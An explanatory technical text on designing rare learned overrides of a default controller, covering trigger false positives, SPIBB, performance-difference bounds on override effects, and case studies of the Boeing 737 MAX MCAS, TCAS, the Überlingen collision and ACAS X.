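Perfect sensitivity would raise the share of warranted overrides only from 9.0% to 9.1%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 50%. When overrides are rarely needed, improving this share depends almost entirely on firing less often in ordinary cases.

The value of a trigger that is wrong ten times out of eleven depends on how much a correct override gains and how much a needless one loses. If a correct override gains 10 points and a needless one loses 1, the trigger above gains 990 points and loses 999, which is slightly worse than having no override. If a needless override does no harm, the trigger is useful, but reviewers will still spend most of their time on false triggers.

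One remedy is to screen the cases first. Suppose a simple threshold passes 2% of cases, including all those that need an override. The learned trigger then receives 2,000 cases, of which 100 need an override. With the same error rates, it fires 118 times, and 84% of those firings are correct. Its error rates will probably be worse, however, because the ordinary cases that pass the screen are the ones most similar to those that need an override. With a false-positive rate of 10% among these ordinary cases, only about a third of the firings would be correct.

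A second test after the trigger can help in the same way if it makes different mistakes from the trigger. A physical simulation of the proposed action might, but another network trained on the same records often won't.

The error rates are hard to measure. A log of 10,000 cases would contain about ten that needed an override, so one more or one fewer miss would change the measured sensitivity by 10 percentage points.

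### Triggers that flicker

If a trigger fires at 90% and a line reads 91%, 89%, 91% and 89% on successive steps, control switches between the override and the default controller every time. Switching can itself cause problems, and two controllers that alternate may undo each other's actions. Engineers have three standard remedies.

A *warm-up period* stops the trigger from firing until the system has run long enough for its estimates to settle. In TS2C it lasts 50,000 steps. The teacher drives throughout, with random noise added to its actions so that the data cover more situations, and the value networks learn from the results. Any case that needs an override during the warm-up becomes a missed trigger, and the warm-up doesn't prevent flickering afterwards.

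*Hysteresis* uses one threshold to start the override and a lower one to end it. If the override starts at 90% and ends at 85%, the readings above cause one change of control instead of four. The grid controller's 80% limit for restoring the standard wiring has a similar effect. However, the learned component then stays in control between 85% and 90%, where the default might do just as well. An auditor also needs to know which component was in control before, because at 87% the override is active if the reading is falling from 90% or above, but the default is active if it is rising from 85% or below.

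A *cooldown* prevents the trigger from firing again for a set number of steps after an override. With a cooldown of 12 steps, a week of 2,016 steps can contain at most 156 overrides, even if the trigger condition is met at every step. But a cooldown also blocks a second override when a new fault soon follows the first, or when a repair needs two actions in a row. A designer can add a higher emergency threshold that bypasses the cooldown, but then the limit of 156 no longer holds.

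All three remedies reduce false triggers but risk missed triggers or late releases, and none makes the underlying estimate more accurate.

### Too little data where overrides matter most

A learned component estimates values from past cases, and the cases that need an override are usually rare. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, give a rule for improving on a default without being misled by thin data. Their method, SPIBB, works from a fixed set of records, normally collected while the default was running. It counts how often each action was tried in each state, $N(s,a)$, and compares the count with a minimum, $N_{\min}$. For any pair below the minimum, the new policy copies the default's probability:

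$$\pi(a \mid s) = d(a \mid s) \quad \text{whenever } N(s,a) < N_{\min}$$

The remaining probability goes to the action with the highest estimated value among those with enough records.

For example, a default might choose action A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. The records contain 500 tries of A, 250 of B and 3 of C, and the minimum is 20 tries. C keeps its 10%, even if its three tries went very well. The other 90% goes entirely to A or entirely to B, whichever has the higher estimated value.

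With probability at least $1-\delta$, the new policy's value from the starting state, $\rho(\pi)$, is at least $\rho(d) - \zeta$, where

$$\zeta = \frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_{\min}}\log\frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}} \;-\; \left[\hat\rho(\pi) - \hat\rho(d)\right]$$

Here $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible total reward, and $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. The bracketed expression is the improvement predicted by a model built from the records. Quadrupling the minimum count halves the first term but also leaves fewer places where the policy can change.

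The guarantee is very weak at the counts used in practice, so the case for SPIBB depends on its experiments. In the main test, a grid world with 25 states and 4 actions, no policy can be worth more than 1, but the guarantee's first term is about 181 with a minimum count of 10, a discount factor of 0.95 and $\delta = 0.05$. Reducing that term to 0.1 would take roughly 33 million tries of each state-action pair.

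In those experiments, Laroche and colleagues generated datasets and trained policies on them 100,000 times. Ordinary learning from the same records beat the default on average, but its worst 1% of runs were catastrophic, sometimes even with large datasets. The default had tried some actions so rarely that one or two lucky outcomes made them look excellent. SPIBB's worst 1% of runs stayed at or above the default's level, with slight exceptions when both the dataset and the minimum count were very small.

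In randomly generated problems with a bad default, ordinary learning did better than SPIBB, which was too cautious when data were scarce. With a very good default, only the SPIBB methods avoided large losses in the worst 1% of runs. Rare overrides are usually added to a good default, so the second result is the relevant one.

One variant of SPIBB can lower the probability of a rarely tried action but never raise it. This variant lacks the formal guarantee but performed better in most of the tests. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) replaces the hard cut-off with limits that tighten as uncertainty grows and reports gains in both safety and average performance over SPIBB with a minimum count of 10.

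The rule can block a rare override because there are too few records of alternatives to the default. Suppose a grid controller makes a decision every five minutes and needs an override once in 1,000 decisions. A year's records contain about 105 such cases. If these fall into 20 kinds of situation, and operators tried something other than the default in a tenth of them, the records contain about one alternative for every two kinds. SPIBB would leave all of them to the default. If the default always does nothing, there are no records of any alternative, and SPIBB can never depart from it.

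Simulation can supply the missing tries if the simulator is accurate in rare conditions. Pooling similar states is another option. For a simulated helicopter task, Laroche and colleagues counted each recorded try partly towards nearby states, with less weight for more distant ones. Over 300 runs, an ordinary deep Q-network performed worse on average than the default, while the SPIBB version performed better. Pooling assumes that nearby states behave alike, which is least certain close to a breaking point, where a small change in load can make a stable grid fail.

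### When the outcome itself is rare

Even a large dataset may contain little information if the outcome to prevent is rare. *Policy Learning With Rare Outcomes* (Hatamyar and Kreif, 2023) studied this using simulated patients and methods that learned from past records whom to treat. The bad outcome affected 40–55% of people in some simulations and 2–6% in others. A perfect rule would treat exactly those who benefit. Each learned rule was scored by the share of the perfect rule's gain that it captured, with both gains measured against doing the opposite for everyone.

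The table gives results for two methods when everyone with an estimated benefit is treated. Causal forests are collections of decision trees built to estimate who benefits. Bayesian additive regression trees (BART) add up many small trees to predict outcomes.

| Who benefits depends on | Method | Outcome | 500 records | 5,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One characteristic | Causal forest | common | 87% | 97% |
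| One characteristic | Causal forest | rare | 41% | 69% |
| One characteristic | BART | common | 67% | 97% |
| One characteristic | BART | rare | 35% | 66% |
| Several characteristics | Causal forest | common | 43% | 81% |
| Several characteristics | Causal forest | rare | 55% | 73% |
| Several characteristics | BART | common | 26% | 84% |
| Several characteristics | BART | rare | 8% | 72% |

When one characteristic decided who benefited, the captured gain at 500 records was roughly half as large with rare outcomes as with common ones, and it was still smaller at 5,000 records. The more complicated task showed no such pattern. At 500 records, causal forests did better with the rare outcome than with the common one, while BART almost failed with the rare outcome. The simulations with rare and common outcomes also used different formulas for who benefits, so comparing them doesn't isolate the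 effect of rarity.

Earlier research had led Hatamyar and Kreif to expect BART to do well with rare outcomes, so its 8% is still a useful warning that a designer can't safely choose a trigger's learning method by its general reputation. The problem is also harder for an override, because a system that nearly always follows its default has very few records of anything else, whereas about a quarter of the simulated patients had received the treatment.

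### Taking over state by state

A learned component can gather the missing evidence by acting, starting with a little control and gaining more where it does well. Gassert and Althoff call their version of this "shadow mode", although their learner does act during training. In the stricter sense of the term, the system only records what the trigger and override would have done. These records can show how often the trigger would fire, but not whether the override would have worked, because its actions are never carried out.

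Gassert and Althoff used a simple task in which a point moves across a square towards a goal. In 95% of episodes, the square has a wall somewhere in it. The default controller heads straight for the goal. This is ideal unless the wall is in the way, in which case the point gets stuck. Gassert and Althoff tested two triggers, the learned decision number described earlier and a comparison of estimated action values, with five training runs each.

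With either trigger, the combined policy reached the goal more often than the default alone, and the default still made over 90% of the moves. Gassert and Althoff mapped the value comparison for one layout and found that the learner took control mainly behind the wall, where the default fails. A learner without the default never mastered the task when the only reward was for reaching the goal.

Each trigger had a weakness early in training. With the decision number and a reward only at the goal, the learner settled on always using the default. Penalising proposals that were far from the default's move fixed this. With the value comparison, the learner took control more often at the start, when its value estimates were worst, because the value network was initialised randomly. That is harmless in a toy task, but real equipment would need a warm-up period or a minimum count like SPIBB's.

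The task also avoids the shortage of data. Walls appear in nearly every episode, so the learner gets constant practice at correcting the default's one fault. If the default failed once in 1,000 episodes, the learner would need many thousands of episodes to get as much practice.

### The broken leg

Sometimes a single cue justifies an override even when there are no records of the same situation. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) retells an example from the psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. A statistical table gives Professor Glotz a 90% chance of going to the cinema on a Friday. This Friday he has a broken leg. The table has no entry for broken legs, but anyone who knows about his should put the chance near zero.

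On ordinary Fridays, the odds are 9 to 1 that Glotz goes out. A cue makes staying at home the better prediction only if it is more than nine times as common on the Fridays he stays in as on the Fridays he goes out. If looking tired is three times as common, seeing him tired lowers his chance of going out from 90% to 75%, so the table's prediction is still more likely to be right.

A better default needs fewer overrides, so the cue for an override must be stronger. When 1 case in 1,000 needs an override, the odds are 999 to 1 against. The trigger in the earlier calculation is 99 times as likely to fire in a case that needs an override as in one that doesn't, so after it fires, the odds are still about 10 to 1 against. Overriding is then worthwhile only if a correct override gains more than about ten times what a needless one loses.

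A broken leg has other qualities that a trigger's designer might look for. The table doesn't include it, and it's easy to confirm. It also physically limits anyone who has one, so nobody needs records of Glotz with a broken leg to predict its effect on him. In a power grid, a notice that a line is out for repair might have the same qualities. A learned component that reads the same measurements as the default has no such extra information, so the only reason to let it take over is that it makes better estimates from those measurements.

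People who believe they have found an exception to a rule (a "broken leg") are often wrong. Recht cites a review of 136 comparisons of clinicians' judgement with mechanical rules. The rules were clearly more accurate in 46%, the two were about equal in 48%, and the clinicians were clearly better in fewer than 6%. In a later review of 48 comparisons, statistical methods did better in 52% and clinicians in 10%. Most of these studies compared clinicians with rules across all cases, so they don't directly test someone who departs from the rule only occasionally. They still suggest that a person's confidence that a case is an exception is poor evidence that it is one.

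Meehl accepted that a clinician may notice something a statistical table misses, but he wanted a count of how often such guesses turn out to be right. Recht argues that this standard almost guarantees that the statistical method will win. Once everyone agrees to judge predictions by their average score on the same recorded facts, the best method is the rule that scores best on average for each group of similar cases, and that rule is statistical.

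A designer can group past learned overrides by the cue that triggered them and withdraw any cue with a poor record. The score used to judge overrides has to weight each error by the harm it causes, or the evaluation will favour never overriding. If 1 case in 1,000 needs an override, a perfect override raises the share of correct decisions by only 0.1 percentage points, even when each of those cases would otherwise have caused a blackout.

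## How much can rare overrides change what the system does?

An override that acts in one decision out of 1,000 can determine whether a grid stays up, or it may make no difference. A low intervention rate therefore guarantees nothing by itself. An exact formula relating the value of the default policy to that of the policy with overrides shows what else must be limited.

### Adding up the overrides

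In *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002), Kakade and Langford proved that the difference in value between any two policies is a sum of advantages. Researchers now call this the performance difference lemma, and *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) traces it to Howard's 1960 work.

Suppose that the composite policy $\pi$ starts in state $s_0$ and passes through $s_1$, $s_2$ and so on, taking action $a_t$ and earning reward $r_t$ at step $t$. The advantage of each action over the default $d$ is

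$$A^d(s_t,a_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_t + \gamma V^d(s_{t+1})\right] - V^d(s_t)$$

If we multiply each advantage by $\gamma^t$ and add them up, $V^d(s_1)$ appears twice with weight $\gamma$, once with a plus sign from step 0 and once with a minus sign from step 1, so it cancels. Every later value cancels in the same way. This leaves the composite's total discounted reward minus $V^d(s_0)$, which is the difference between the two policies' values.

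When the trigger doesn't fire, the composite does what the default would do, and the average advantage of the default over itself is zero. Those steps drop out of the sum:

$$V^{\pi}(s_0) - V^d(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, g(s_t)\, A^d\big(s_t, o(s_t)\big)\right]$$

Adding the trigger $g$ and the override $o$ changes the value by the sum of the overrides' advantages, weighted by how often and how soon the composite policy reaches the states where the overrides act.

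For example, when the made-up power grid from the first section starts out strained, the policy that rewires only under strain makes one override. That override has an advantage of 3.6, so it raises the value from the default's 5.5 to 9.1. The policy that rewires at every step makes, after discounting, an average of 2.09 overrides under strain and 6.04 in calm conditions. The overrides under strain gain 7.5 points and the calm ones lose 4.9, so the value rises by only 2.6, to 8.1.

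The second policy operates under strain more often because its needless rewiring keeps causing strain. Some of the points it gains under strain therefore come from repairing its own damage. A reviewer who examined only the overrides made under strain would credit it with 7.5 points, compared with 3.6 for the selective policy, although it is the worse policy.

*Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) describes the lemma as splitting an improvement into the old policy's advantages and how often the new policy visits each state. For an override, the old policy is the default. An engineer can estimate the advantages by trying single overrides in a simulator, but has to run the composite policy to find out how often it visits each state.

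### What a low rate limits

Let $\rho$ be the intervention rate over all the composite policy's steps, with later steps discounted, and let $A_{\max}$ be the largest advantage, positive or negative, that any override can have. The discounted steps add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so

$$\left|V^{\pi}(s_0) - V^d(s_0)\right| \le \frac{\rho\, A_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

With an intervention rate of 0.001, a largest advantage of 10 and a discount factor of 0.99, the limit is 1 point. If a wrong override can cause an accident that loses 1,000 points, the limit rises to 100 points, which equals the value of a policy that earns 1 point at every step at this discount factor. A low rate therefore guarantees very little unless something also limits the harm from each override.

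When every reward lies between 0 and 1, no value can exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, so $A_{\max}$ is at most 100 in this example, and the bound is 10 points at a rate of 0.001. Suppose a grid would stay calm forever under the default, but a faulty trigger fires with probability 0.001 at each step and the override always causes a permanent blackout. The grid's value falls from 100 to about 91, a loss close to the bound.

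Discounting matters when computing $\rho$ from a log because early steps count for more. If the trigger fires only on the first step of each 1,000-step episode, the plain intervention rate is 0.1%, but the discounted rate is 1%. If $A_{\max}$ is 10, the correct limit is 10 points, but using the plain rate would give a limit of 1 point.

For tasks with a fixed length and no discounting, the version of the lemma in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* gives a simpler limit, which is the expected number of overrides per episode times $A_{\max}$. If a grid controller makes 40 overrides in a week and each could gain or lose at most 10 points, the week's total could change by up to 400 points.

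The most an override can gain may differ greatly from the most it can lose. It can gain only as much as the default leaves to be gained, which is at most 3.6 points in any state of the made-up grid. Its possible loss depends on the worst action it is allowed to take. If the override could also disconnect the supply, doing so on a calm grid would lose 9 of the expected 10 points, leaving only the 1 point from the current step. Improving the default reduces the possible gain, while the possible loss from the worst action stays the same or grows.

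### Up to the first firing

If the default and the composite policy run from the same starting state, with the same changes in demand and the same equipment faults, they take the same actions and pass through the same states until the trigger first fires. If it never fires, the whole episode is identical.

The chance that an episode contains at least one firing is therefore the same whether or not the override can act. An operator can measure it by running the default with the trigger in shadow mode and counting the episodes in which the trigger would have fired. This works for any trigger, even one that nobody can interpret, provided it receives the same inputs and keeps the same internal memory as in live use. The trial must also cover the conditions the system will meet later, and operators must not behave differently because they know the override is off.

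The chance that the trigger fires during an episode also limits the override's effect. If an episode's total reward always lies between 0 and 100, and the trigger fires in 2% of episodes, the override can change the average total by at most 2 points. This holds whatever the override does after taking over, because the other 98% of episodes don't change. The limit is useful when most episodes contain no firing and the worst outcome is tolerable, but not very useful when an accident can lower the total by millions of points.

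Long episodes make a firing likely even when the chance per step is small. If the trigger fires with probability $q$ at each step, independently of earlier steps, the chance of at least one firing in $T$ steps is

$$1 - (1-q)^T$$

If an override has a 0.1% chance of firing at each step, the chance that it fires at least once is about 10% over 100 steps, 63% over 1,000, and 87% over the 2,016 steps of a simulated grid week. A trigger that fires on one step in 1,000 would therefore alter most weeks.

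Real firings are rarely independent, because an overloaded line tends to stay overloaded. If firings come in bursts of ten, an average rate of 0.1% means one burst per 10,000 steps, so only about 10% of 1,000-step episodes contain one, compared with 63% if firings were independent. Counting affected episodes directly avoids any assumption about clustering.

The recordings also show where the first override would act. Engineers can load those situations into a simulator and compare the override's action with the default's before the override controls a real system.

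### After the first firing

After the override acts, the system may enter states that the default never reaches on its own. Recordings made with the default don't include these states, so the trigger may respond to them in ways nobody has observed.

Kakade and Langford worked out how much this can cost for a simple kind of mixture. At each step, their new policy follows an alternative policy with probability $\alpha$ and the old policy otherwise. This is an override with a coin flip as its trigger. Let $\mathbb{A}$ be the alternative's average advantage over the states that the old policy visits, and let $\varepsilon$ be the largest size of its expected advantage in any state. The improvement is at least

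$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\left(\mathbb{A} - \frac{2\alpha\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma(1-\alpha)}\right)$$

The first term is the gain predicted from only the states the old policy visits. The second accounts for the possibility that earlier overrides have moved the system into other states, where the alternative does worse.

Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.99 and $\varepsilon$ is 10. At an override rate of 0.1%, the second term is 1.8, so the formula guarantees an improvement if the average advantage in the default's states exceeds 1.8. At a rate of 1%, the second term is 9.95. Since the average advantage can't exceed 10, the formula would guarantee an improvement for almost no overrides. A discount factor of 0.99 gives weight to roughly the next 100 steps, and at a 1% rate an earlier override has probably occurred within that time.

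An override that fails to qualify may still be harmless, because the formula covers the worst case. Kakade and Langford say they can construct a two-state example in which the bound is exact, but they don't include it. The formula doesn't carry over directly to ordinary triggers, which fire in particular states rather than at random.

Kakade and Langford call the underlying problem "measure mismatch". Suppose the default visits a certain state once in 100,000 steps and the composite policy visits it once in 1,000. An error in the estimated advantage there counts 100 times as much in live use as in a test on the default's records. An override can therefore pass such a test with a small average error and still do badly in operation. Their remedy is to start training runs from a wide spread of states, including ones the current policy seldom reaches. For a rare override, a simulator could start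 test episodes in the states that overrides lead to.

Overrides can also set off more overrides. The policy that rewired a calm grid did this, and so can a controller that relieves one overloaded line by moving power onto another. If each override leads to an average of $m$ further ones, and $m$ is below 1, a single original firing produces an average total of

$$1 + m + m^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-m}$$

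With $m = 0.5$ the total is 2, and with $m = 0.9$ it is 10, so an original firing rate of 0.1% becomes a live intervention rate of about 1%. At $m = 1$ or above, only the length of the episode limits the expected number. A cooldown spaces the overrides out but doesn't necessarily end the chain.

Shadow mode can't reveal these chains, and it can also overstate the number of overrides. If a line stays above the threshold for ten steps under the default, the shadow log will contain ten firings, although one successful override might have cleared the overload. Shadow mode gives the exact chance of at least one firing, but its count of firings may be too high or too low.

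### Limits on number and size

Suppose that software outside the learned component allows at most $k$ overrides per episode, and that no permitted override can lose more than $c$ points compared with letting the default act. The performance difference sum then has at most $k$ terms, none of them below $-c$, and discounting only makes them smaller. Compared with the default, the composite policy loses at most

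$$k \times c$$

If each of three overrides can lose at most 10 points on average, together they can lose at most 30 on average, even if the trigger fires at the worst possible moments and the override always picks the worst permitted action. A single episode can lose more than 30, because each advantage is an average over everything that might follow.

A designer can bound the expected loss by combining the cap with the chance of a first firing. If a proportion $p$ of episodes contains any firing, a cap of $k$ overrides per episode limits the expected number of overrides per episode to at most $p \times k$. If each override loses at most $c$, the expected loss per episode is at most $p \times k \times c$. For example, with a firing in 10% of episodes, a cap of three and a largest loss of 10 points, the expected loss is at most 3 points. The designer can measure $p$ with the default alone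 and enforce $k$ in software, and doesn't have to predict how often the trigger will fire after the first override because the cap limits the total.

The value of $c$ is harder to establish. It must account for all the later consequences of an override while the default controller keeps running, and hold in every state where an override might act, including states that earlier overrides created.

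For adjustable settings, limiting the size of each override can help. Suppose each degree of change in a heating set point loses at most 2 points and an override may change it by at most 1.5 degrees. Then $c$ is 3, and five overrides can lose at most 15 points. But five changes in the same direction would put the setting 7.5 degrees from the default's, where another degree may lose far more than 2 points. The designer can prevent this by also limiting the total distance from the default's setting to, say, 1.5 degrees. The budget rule of Mguni and colleagues also works with a general allowance instead of a count of actions, so large changes can use up more of it than small ones.

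Switching actions have no useful measure of size, since opening a circuit breaker is one action whether it affects a street or a city. For these actions, we can get a value for $c$ from the default's ability to undo an override. If, within 12 steps of an override, the default returns the system to where it would otherwise have been, and each of those steps loses at most 0.5 points, then $c$ is at most 6. This argument fails if the system can reach a state during those 12 steps from which it cannot recover.

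With any cap, false triggers may also use up the allowance before a real emergency. Suppose that a trigger fires needlessly twice a week on average, at random times, and that an emergency comes at the end of the week. With a cap of three overrides a week, the chance that none is left is about 32%. Raising the cap to five lowers that chance to about 5% but increases the largest possible loss from $3c$ to $5c$. Reducing false triggers also makes running out less likely, without increasing the largest possible loss.

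When the allowance runs out, the default controller handles whatever comes next. That may be disastrous in an emergency the default can't manage, but the operator would have had the same outcome without the override.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), an override in the flight controls of Boeing's 737 MAX, limited the size of each command but not their combined size. Because MCAS was hand-written rather than learned, the case is relevant to the design of overrides but not to the reliability of learned components.

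The aircraft had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing's early tests and analysis suggested that the engines would affect handling at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Boeing added MCAS partly to meet certification rules on handling. It also wanted the aircraft to handle so much like its predecessor that pilots would need no simulator training, according to *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report on the crash of Lion Air Flight 610 by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee.

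The default controller was a pilot flying by hand. MCAS activated when the autopilot was off, the wing flaps were up and the measured angle of attack exceeded a threshold that depended on the aircraft's speed. It then moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. MCAS was meant for unusual manoeuvres, so it would rarely have activated if its trigger had worked correctly.

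The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS used only one per flight. Two flight computers ran MCAS on alternate flights, and each read the sensor on its own side. On 28 October 2018, engineers fitted a replacement left-hand sensor to the Lion Air aircraft. KNKT concluded that the replacement was misaligned by about 21 degrees. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea the next day, about 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's notice *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*.

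Boeing had designed a warning to appear when the sensors differed by at least 10 degrees for 10 seconds. Because of a software error, it worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which about 20% of airlines had chosen and Lion Air had not. Boeing regarded the warning as supplementary information that pilots didn't need for safe flight. A trigger that applied the same 10-degree limit to its own inputs would have stayed inactive, because the sensors disagreed by 21 degrees.

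The limit on each MCAS command depended on the angle of attack and the speed. Pilots could stop or reverse a command with the trim switches on the control wheel, but using the switches also reset the system. If the measured angle was still too high five seconds later, it issued another command. Boeing had assumed that pilots would use the switches to return the aircraft completely to neutral trim each time.

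As a made-up example, suppose each command moves the stabilizer 2 degrees towards nose-down and the pilot reverses 1.5 degrees of that. After eight rounds, the stabilizer is 4 degrees from where it began, although no command exceeded 2 degrees. In the terms used above, $k$ had no limit. The counter used by Mguni and colleagues only falls during an episode, but the MCAS allowance returned in full after each reset.

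During development, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and gave it new authority limits, though the limit at high speed hardly changed. At low speed, the stabilizer had to move for more than three seconds to reach the new limit. Boeing rated a wrong command up to the full low-speed limit as a "minor" hazard and kept the overall rating at "major", its rating for wrong commands at high speed. In Boeing's simulator tests, MCAS could run to its limit and beyond before the pilots responded, and they could recover just by pulling on the control column.

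Boeing did not examine repeated wrong activations of MCAS, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, which quotes the Indonesian investigators. Boeing had followed official guidance that pilots would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air pilots took longer. The investigators concluded that the assumptions about crew response, "coupled with the repetitive MCAS activations", were wrong. Boeing had tested the harm from single commands, but the Lion Air crew faced a series and had to recover from each command before the next.

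Boeing had also removed one way for pilots to stop an unwanted command. On other 737s, pulling back on the control column interrupts any automatic trim that pushes the nose down. MCAS had to work while a pilot was pulling back, so Boeing disabled this interruption whenever MCAS was active. Pilots could still cut power to the stabilizer motor with two switches between the seats.

The previous flight had the same faulty sensor, but its crew used those switches and reached Jakarta. Its captain reported disagreements in the speed and altitude readings but didn't mention the switches or the difficulty of controlling the aircraft. The next flight's captain repeatedly countered MCAS and held the altitude. He then gave control to the first officer without explaining how much trimming the aircraft needed, and the first officer trimmed too little.

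KNKT also found faults in maintenance, the airline's reporting and the crew's coordination. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) notes that the final report lists nine contributing factors, including reliance on a single sensor, so MCAS alone doesn't explain the accident.

The earlier calculation assumes independent firings, so it would have been badly misleading here. MCAS activations might have been extremely rare across all flights, but on this flight one faulty sensor kept the trigger condition true, so each reset led to another activation. A per-flight limit on total nose-down movement that the trim switches could not reset would have stopped the series, but it could also have left MCAS unavailable if the aircraft had later reached a dangerous angle of attack.

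## How do aircraft collision alerts keep overrides rare and safe?

Airliners have carried automatic collision-avoidance systems since the 1990s, making them the longest-tested example of a rare override. The default is the planned flight, which pilots and air traffic controllers manage together. In roughly the last minute before a possible collision, an onboard computer can interrupt the plan with a *resolution advisory*, an instruction such as "climb" or "do not descend".

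The established system, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), follows hand-written rules. Its successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), looks up its decisions in a table. Engineers computed the table in advance from a probabilistic model of how aircraft and pilots behave, using dynamic programming, which works backwards from the possible outcomes. ACAS X did not learn by trial and error, and the table doesn't change during a flight. It is still relevant to learned overrides because an optimiser, rather than a person, chose the individual decisions. With both systems, pilots usually carry out the advisory, although some aircraft can fly it automatically.

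Advisories are rare because encounters with other aircraft are rare. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018), which helped to develop both systems, put the rate in US airspace at 0.0163 encounters per flight hour, or one every 61 hours. ACAS X makes a decision every second, so it makes about 220,000 decisions for each encounter, and not every encounter leads to an advisory.

### The rules in TCAS

Two collisions, over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986, led the United States to require a system that works independently of air traffic control. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe how TCAS reaches a decision:

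1. It extends the paths of both aircraft in straight lines. If the time to their closest approach and the projected miss distance are both below set thresholds, it issues an alert.
2. If the situation calls for a manoeuvre, it projects a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming that the pilot takes five seconds to respond. It picks the direction that leaves more vertical distance between the aircraft.
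3. It then picks the weakest advisory in that direction that gives enough separation. If descending at 1,500 feet per minute is enough, it doesn't ask for 2,500.

Many other rules handle noisy sensors and unusual situations. For example, TCAS withholds an advisory when its estimate of the other aircraft's track is very uncertain.

The usual measure of safety is the *risk ratio*, the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. In a near mid-air collision, two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In simulations by MIT Lincoln Laboratory, the current version of TCAS had a risk ratio of 12.29% when only one aircraft carried it, which is about an 8-fold reduction in risk. When both aircraft carried it and both pilots responded, the ratio was 1.59%. If one of those pilots ignored the advisory, the ratio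 rose to 9.61%, so one unresponsive pilot removed most of the benefit of equipping the second aircraft.

The main weakness of TCAS is false triggers. A straight-line projection can't distinguish an aircraft about to level off 1,000 feet above another from one that will keep descending into it. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) reports that in some situations more than 80% of TCAS alerts occurred during normal procedures that posed no collision risk. In over four years of US monitoring, 51% of advisories involved aircraft keeping 500 feet apart vertically by sight, and another 12% involved approaches to parallel runways. Frequent false triggers distract pilots and may lead them to distrust genuine alerts.

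Correcting the rules was slow. According to *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013), the current version of TCAS took nearly six years to develop and validate, although it made only a few changes. An expert quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation said that only "a small set of people really understand the pseudocode" in which the rules are written. Hand-written rules with thousands of interacting conditions can be as hard to audit as a table of numbers, even if they are readable in principle.

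### The Überlingen collision

On 1 July 2002, two aircraft with working TCAS units collided over Überlingen in Germany. *Understanding Realistic Attacks on Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2020) recounts that TCAS advised the crew of DHL Flight 611 to descend and the crew of Bashkirian Airlines Flight 2937 to climb. An air traffic controller had told the Bashkirian crew to descend, and they followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. If both crews had obeyed TCAS, the aircraft would have missed each other.

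The rules then didn't make clear whether an advisory took precedence over a controller's instruction. The controller, the default here, kept issuing instructions after the advisory, the override, had begun. One crew followed the controller and the other followed the advisory. The formula for a composite policy assumes that exactly one component is in charge at any moment, but no procedure ensured that here.

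The TCAS software also had a fault. It was designed on the assumption that pilots would comply, and it did not allow the reversal the situation required. Kochenderfer and colleagues say that changing the DHL crew's advisory from "descend" to "climb" would have prevented the collision.

Aviation authorities changed the procedures and the software. Pilots must now follow an advisory unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and must never manoeuvre opposite to the advisory. Under international rules, they are expected to respond within five seconds to a first advisory and within 2.5 seconds to later ones. Controllers must stop giving an aircraft separation instructions once they know its crew is responding to an advisory. The current version of TCAS can reverse an advisory in more situations than earlier versions could.

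### How ACAS X computes its table

ACAS X treats an encounter as a Markov decision process. For vertical manoeuvres, the state has five variables:

- the difference in altitude between the two aircraft
- the vertical speed of the aircraft carrying ACAS X
- the vertical speed of the other aircraft, called the *intruder*
- the previous advisory
- the time $\tau$ until the aircraft are no longer safely separated horizontally

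The last variable replaces the horizontal positions and speeds, which vertical advisories can't control. Including them separately would make the table far too large. The state has to include the previous advisory because the penalty for "climb" depends on whether the pilot has just received "descend".

A near collision carries a very large penalty, and issuing an advisory carries a small one. Strengthening an advisory or reversing its direction adds further penalties. The penalty for issuing an advisory serves the same purpose as the penalty for taking control in a lazy-MDP. In the model, the intruder accelerates up or down at random, and the pilot's response delay varies.

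The computation starts at $\tau = 0$, where the outcome is known, and works backwards. For every state $s$ and advisory $a$, including no advisory, it calculates the expected total cost

$$Q(s,a) = c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \min_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here $c(s,a)$ is the immediate cost and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability of reaching state $s'$ one step later. The costs one step before the possible collision depend only on the outcomes at $\tau = 0$. The costs two steps before depend only on the costs already computed, and so on back through the encounter. The method handles each state only once per step, even though the possible flight paths outnumber the particles in the universe. Kochenderfer and colleagues needed about 10 minutes on a desktop computer to produce a 300-megabyte table.

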